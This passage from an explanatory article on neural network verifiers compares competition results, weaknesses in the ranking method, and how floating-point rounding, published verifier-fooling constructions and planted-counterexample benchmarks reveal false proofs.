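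|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

These percentages are of all test images. At 8/255, the DiffAI-trained ResNet34 in the GPUPoly evaluation classified about 36% of images correctly, and GPUPoly certified 23%. The newer networks have higher accuracy and a higher certified percentage, but they were trained with a different method and verified with a much slower certifier.

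In the 2/255 rows, the wider network classifies more images correctly, but α,β-CROWN certified fewer of them and timed out more than twice as often. Some of the undecided images may well be robust. The 2,994 timeouts across all six networks took about 35 days of computing time in total.

The competition used 60 of these problems, chosen to include many that α,β-CROWN had solved slowly or not at all. α,β-CROWN still solved the most, with 38, followed by Vibecheck with 33, NeuralSAT with 20 and PyRAT with 16.

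### What a place in the ranking leaves out

A tool gets no points on benchmarks it doesn't enter, which penalises specialised tools. Bright supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, and it scored on 11 of the 24 benchmarks. On those 11, it earned 1,000.5 points and PyRAT about 995. PyRAT finished third because it also scored on the other 13, while Bright finished seventh. Their overall places are therefore of very little use in choosing between them for a plain ReLU network.

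The ranking also gives as much credit for finding a counterexample as for a proof. Of the problems α,β-CROWN solved, 37% had counterexamples, and SuperSimple found most of those with a standard attack. If only proofs counted, NeuralSAT would be ahead of PyRAT.

Penalties also explain NeuralSAT's fourth place. It gave 86 wrong answers on safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, and the penalties reduced its score there to zero. If it had answered "unknown" to those 86 problems, it would have scored about 89 points more and finished roughly one point ahead of PyRAT.

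Each benchmark is scaled to the best tool, so a single doubtful result can change other tools' scores. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, which lowered α,β-CROWN's score by 38.5 points. ACT's result is doubtful because it proved only 35 properties on CIFAR-100, where α,β-CROWN proved 127, and gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The transformer benchmark was also unlikely to expose a false proof, since it excluded properties for which a strong attack had found a counterexample. ACT's proofs may be correct, but the fact that nobody has refuted them is weak evidence that they are.

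Teams are also allowed to tune their tools. In 2025, they chose their settings before the organisers released the final test problems, but they already knew the benchmarks. The results therefore show how well the tools perform when their own developers tune them, and an ordinary user may get worse results. Kaulen and colleagues list less tuning among their ideas for future editions. NeuralSAT's developers say that it runs without tuning.

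The competition is more independent than a paper that compares its authors' own method with older ones, but some people have several roles in it. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 benchmarks in the 2026 main track, and participants vote on which benchmarks the track uses. The organisers include developers of Vibecheck, NNV, NeuralSAT, CORA and SuperSimple.

### Do the tools complement each other?

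Totals also don't show which problems each tool solved. Two certifiers that each solve 100 of 200 problems might solve the same 100, or they might solve all 200 between them.

In König's MNIST experiments at Leiden University, described earlier, there were very few problems that all five CPU verifiers could decide. Across 79 networks, no verifier was best on every problem, and the Leiden researchers concluded that running several verifiers could solve more problems than relying on one.

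In the 2026 competition, however, no tool solved more problems than α,β-CROWN on 22 of the 24 main benchmarks. The exceptions were the vision transformer benchmark, where ACT's disputed total of 200 was higher, and TinyImageNet, where Vibecheck solved one more problem.

These findings are compatible because α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each combine several methods. Besides attacks, linear bounds and splitting, α,β-CROWN can use cutting planes and, on small networks, a mixed-integer solver. Its developers pick a combination for each benchmark. The Leiden result is a good reason to try a second tool on problems the first leaves undecided, but judging by the 2026 totals, the gain over a well-tuned α,β-CROWN would probably be small on most of these benchmarks.

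### How rounding can break a correct proof

A proof about exact numbers can fail on a computer even for a tiny network. Take one input x between 0.5 and 1, and let

h = ReLU(x + 2²⁴) and y = h − 2²⁴

In exact arithmetic, y equals x, so y is at least 0.5. In single precision, neighbouring numbers just above 2²⁴ are 2 apart, so the computer rounds x + 2²⁴ to 2²⁴ and y comes out as 0. A proof that y ≥ 0.5 in exact arithmetic therefore does not hold for the program. Conversely, rounding can make the certifier lose a small term that the real network keeps.

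Two groups used this weakness to attack verifiers. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard took trained networks and searched for images that a complete verifier had wrongly declared safe. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier produced false proofs. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues designed networks whose weights hide a whole region of bad behaviour from a complete verifier. They found that tiny random changes to the weights stop their construction, though other constructions might survive them.

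### When both answers counted as correct

Rounding also caused problems in the competition, though nobody had set out to cause them. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware, so an input that broke the property on a team's machine might satisfy it on the organisers' machine. They therefore published two sets of results. The official set required the counterexample to break the property in the organisers' environment, and the alternative set allowed a tolerance of one millionth.

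| Tool | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

The tolerance changed the overall ranking only by putting nnenum ahead of NNV. But the official tables contradict themselves on the 200 CIFAR-100 properties. They list 190 proofs for NNV and 29 counterexamples for α,β-CROWN, so at least 19 properties counted as both true and false. With the tolerance, all 19 became penalties, and NNV fell from first place on that benchmark to last. NNV's 190 answers probably came from its probabilistic method. If so, the contradictions have more to do with how the results were reported than with rounding.

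A proof can be correct even when a result that relies on a tolerance contradicts it. For example, if the true minimum of an output difference is 0.0000005, the property holds, but a tool with a tolerance of one millionth can still "refute" it. This could explain PyRAT's two penalties, both on a benchmark about small camera movements.

Ladner and colleagues changed the rules for 2026. They run every submitted input in one fixed software environment on a CPU, and the input must lie exactly inside the allowed region. If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample counts in full and can show that another tool's proof is wrong. If the output falls short of breaking the property by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't be used to show that a proof is wrong.

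Borderline cases still occurred in the 2026 extended track. On 50 properties of a cruise-control network, α,β-CROWN got credit for 34 proofs, while PyRAT and Vibecheck each got credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one property again counted as both proved and disproved, presumably because of the 10⁻⁴ rule.

### Testing certifiers with planted counterexamples

On most benchmarks, nobody knows the right answer to the hard problems, so a false proof can go unnoticed. *SoundnessBench* (2024) deals with this by using networks trained to give wrong outputs at chosen inputs. The networks are also trained to behave well nearly everywhere else, so that standard attacks miss these counterexamples and a certifier has to attempt a proof. Any proof it reports for a property with a planted counterexample is false.

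The original benchmark contained 206 planted counterexamples and exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, three of the field's best-known tools. Such programming mistakes can occur even when a method is sound in theory.

The 2025 competition included 50 problems of this type, each asking for a proof or counterexample of a false property. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for every one. CORA reported 18 proofs and NeuralSAT 12. The official results gave both tools points for these proofs, while the alternative results penalized all 30. These mistakes are much clearer than PyRAT's two because the properties are known to be false.

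The 2026 version mixed in some true properties, so that a tool could no longer do well by never reporting a proof.

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 7 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 39 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 25 |

CORA had no false proofs this time. α,β-CROWN solved the most problems but scored below Vibecheck because it gave one wrong answer. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark and knows how the traps in it work, which may have helped α,β-CROWN find so many counterexamples.

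A second test, SAT ReLU, turns 100 random logic puzzles with known answers into small networks. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 correctly. CORA gave one wrong answer and SuperSimple gave 14.

### Which tools guarantee floating-point soundness?

Among the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, only PyRAT's developers promise floating-point soundness, and only on a CPU. PyRAT ran on a CPU machine in 2025 and a GPU machine in 2026, and its CIFAR-100 proofs rose from 61 to 88, probably in part because of the faster hardware. But the guarantee doesn't cover proofs computed on the GPU.

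α,β-CROWN can run in single or double precision. Double precision makes rounding errors much smaller, but without outward rounding it doesn't bound them. The certifiers described earlier that do bound them, DeepZ, DeepPoly and GPUPoly, did not compete. The strongest tools in the ranking therefore offer no guarantee against rounding, and the tools with the best guarantees have no recent ranking.

### Are wrong proofs rare enough to ignore?

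One reply to the rounding attacks is that they rely on contrived networks or carefully chosen images that rarely occur in normal use. The 2026 results give this some support. In the main track, the top three tools gave nearly 9,000 correct answers and one wrong answer, which was on a benchmark designed to cause mistakes. Murray's tests of GPUPoly also give it some support, since accounting for rounding inside the certifier eliminated no proofs in double precision.

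However, the competition can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The number of wrong proofs it finds is therefore a minimum, and mistakes are least likely to be found on the hardest problems, where attacks fail.

Branch and bound also makes very small margins more likely, because it stops working on a case as soon as the lower bound rises above zero, however slightly. A proof made of thousands of cases is only as safe as the case with the smallest margin. Requiring each bound to exceed zero by a small safety margin would help, but a margin chosen by guesswork would not guarantee that the proof is correct.

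The risk from rounding also depends on where the network came from. For someone who trains a network and checks it in double precision, bugs in the certifier are probably a greater risk than rounding. If the supplier has a reason to cheat, rounding failures can't be assumed to be rare, because Zombori and colleagues showed how to build a network that causes them deliberately.

Outward rounding would not protect against bugs like those *SoundnessBench* exposed. A more general remedy, which Kaulen and colleagues name as a long-term goal for the competition, is to require each tool to output a proof along with its answer. A separate, much simpler program could then check the proof, so users would no longer have to trust the certifier itself.
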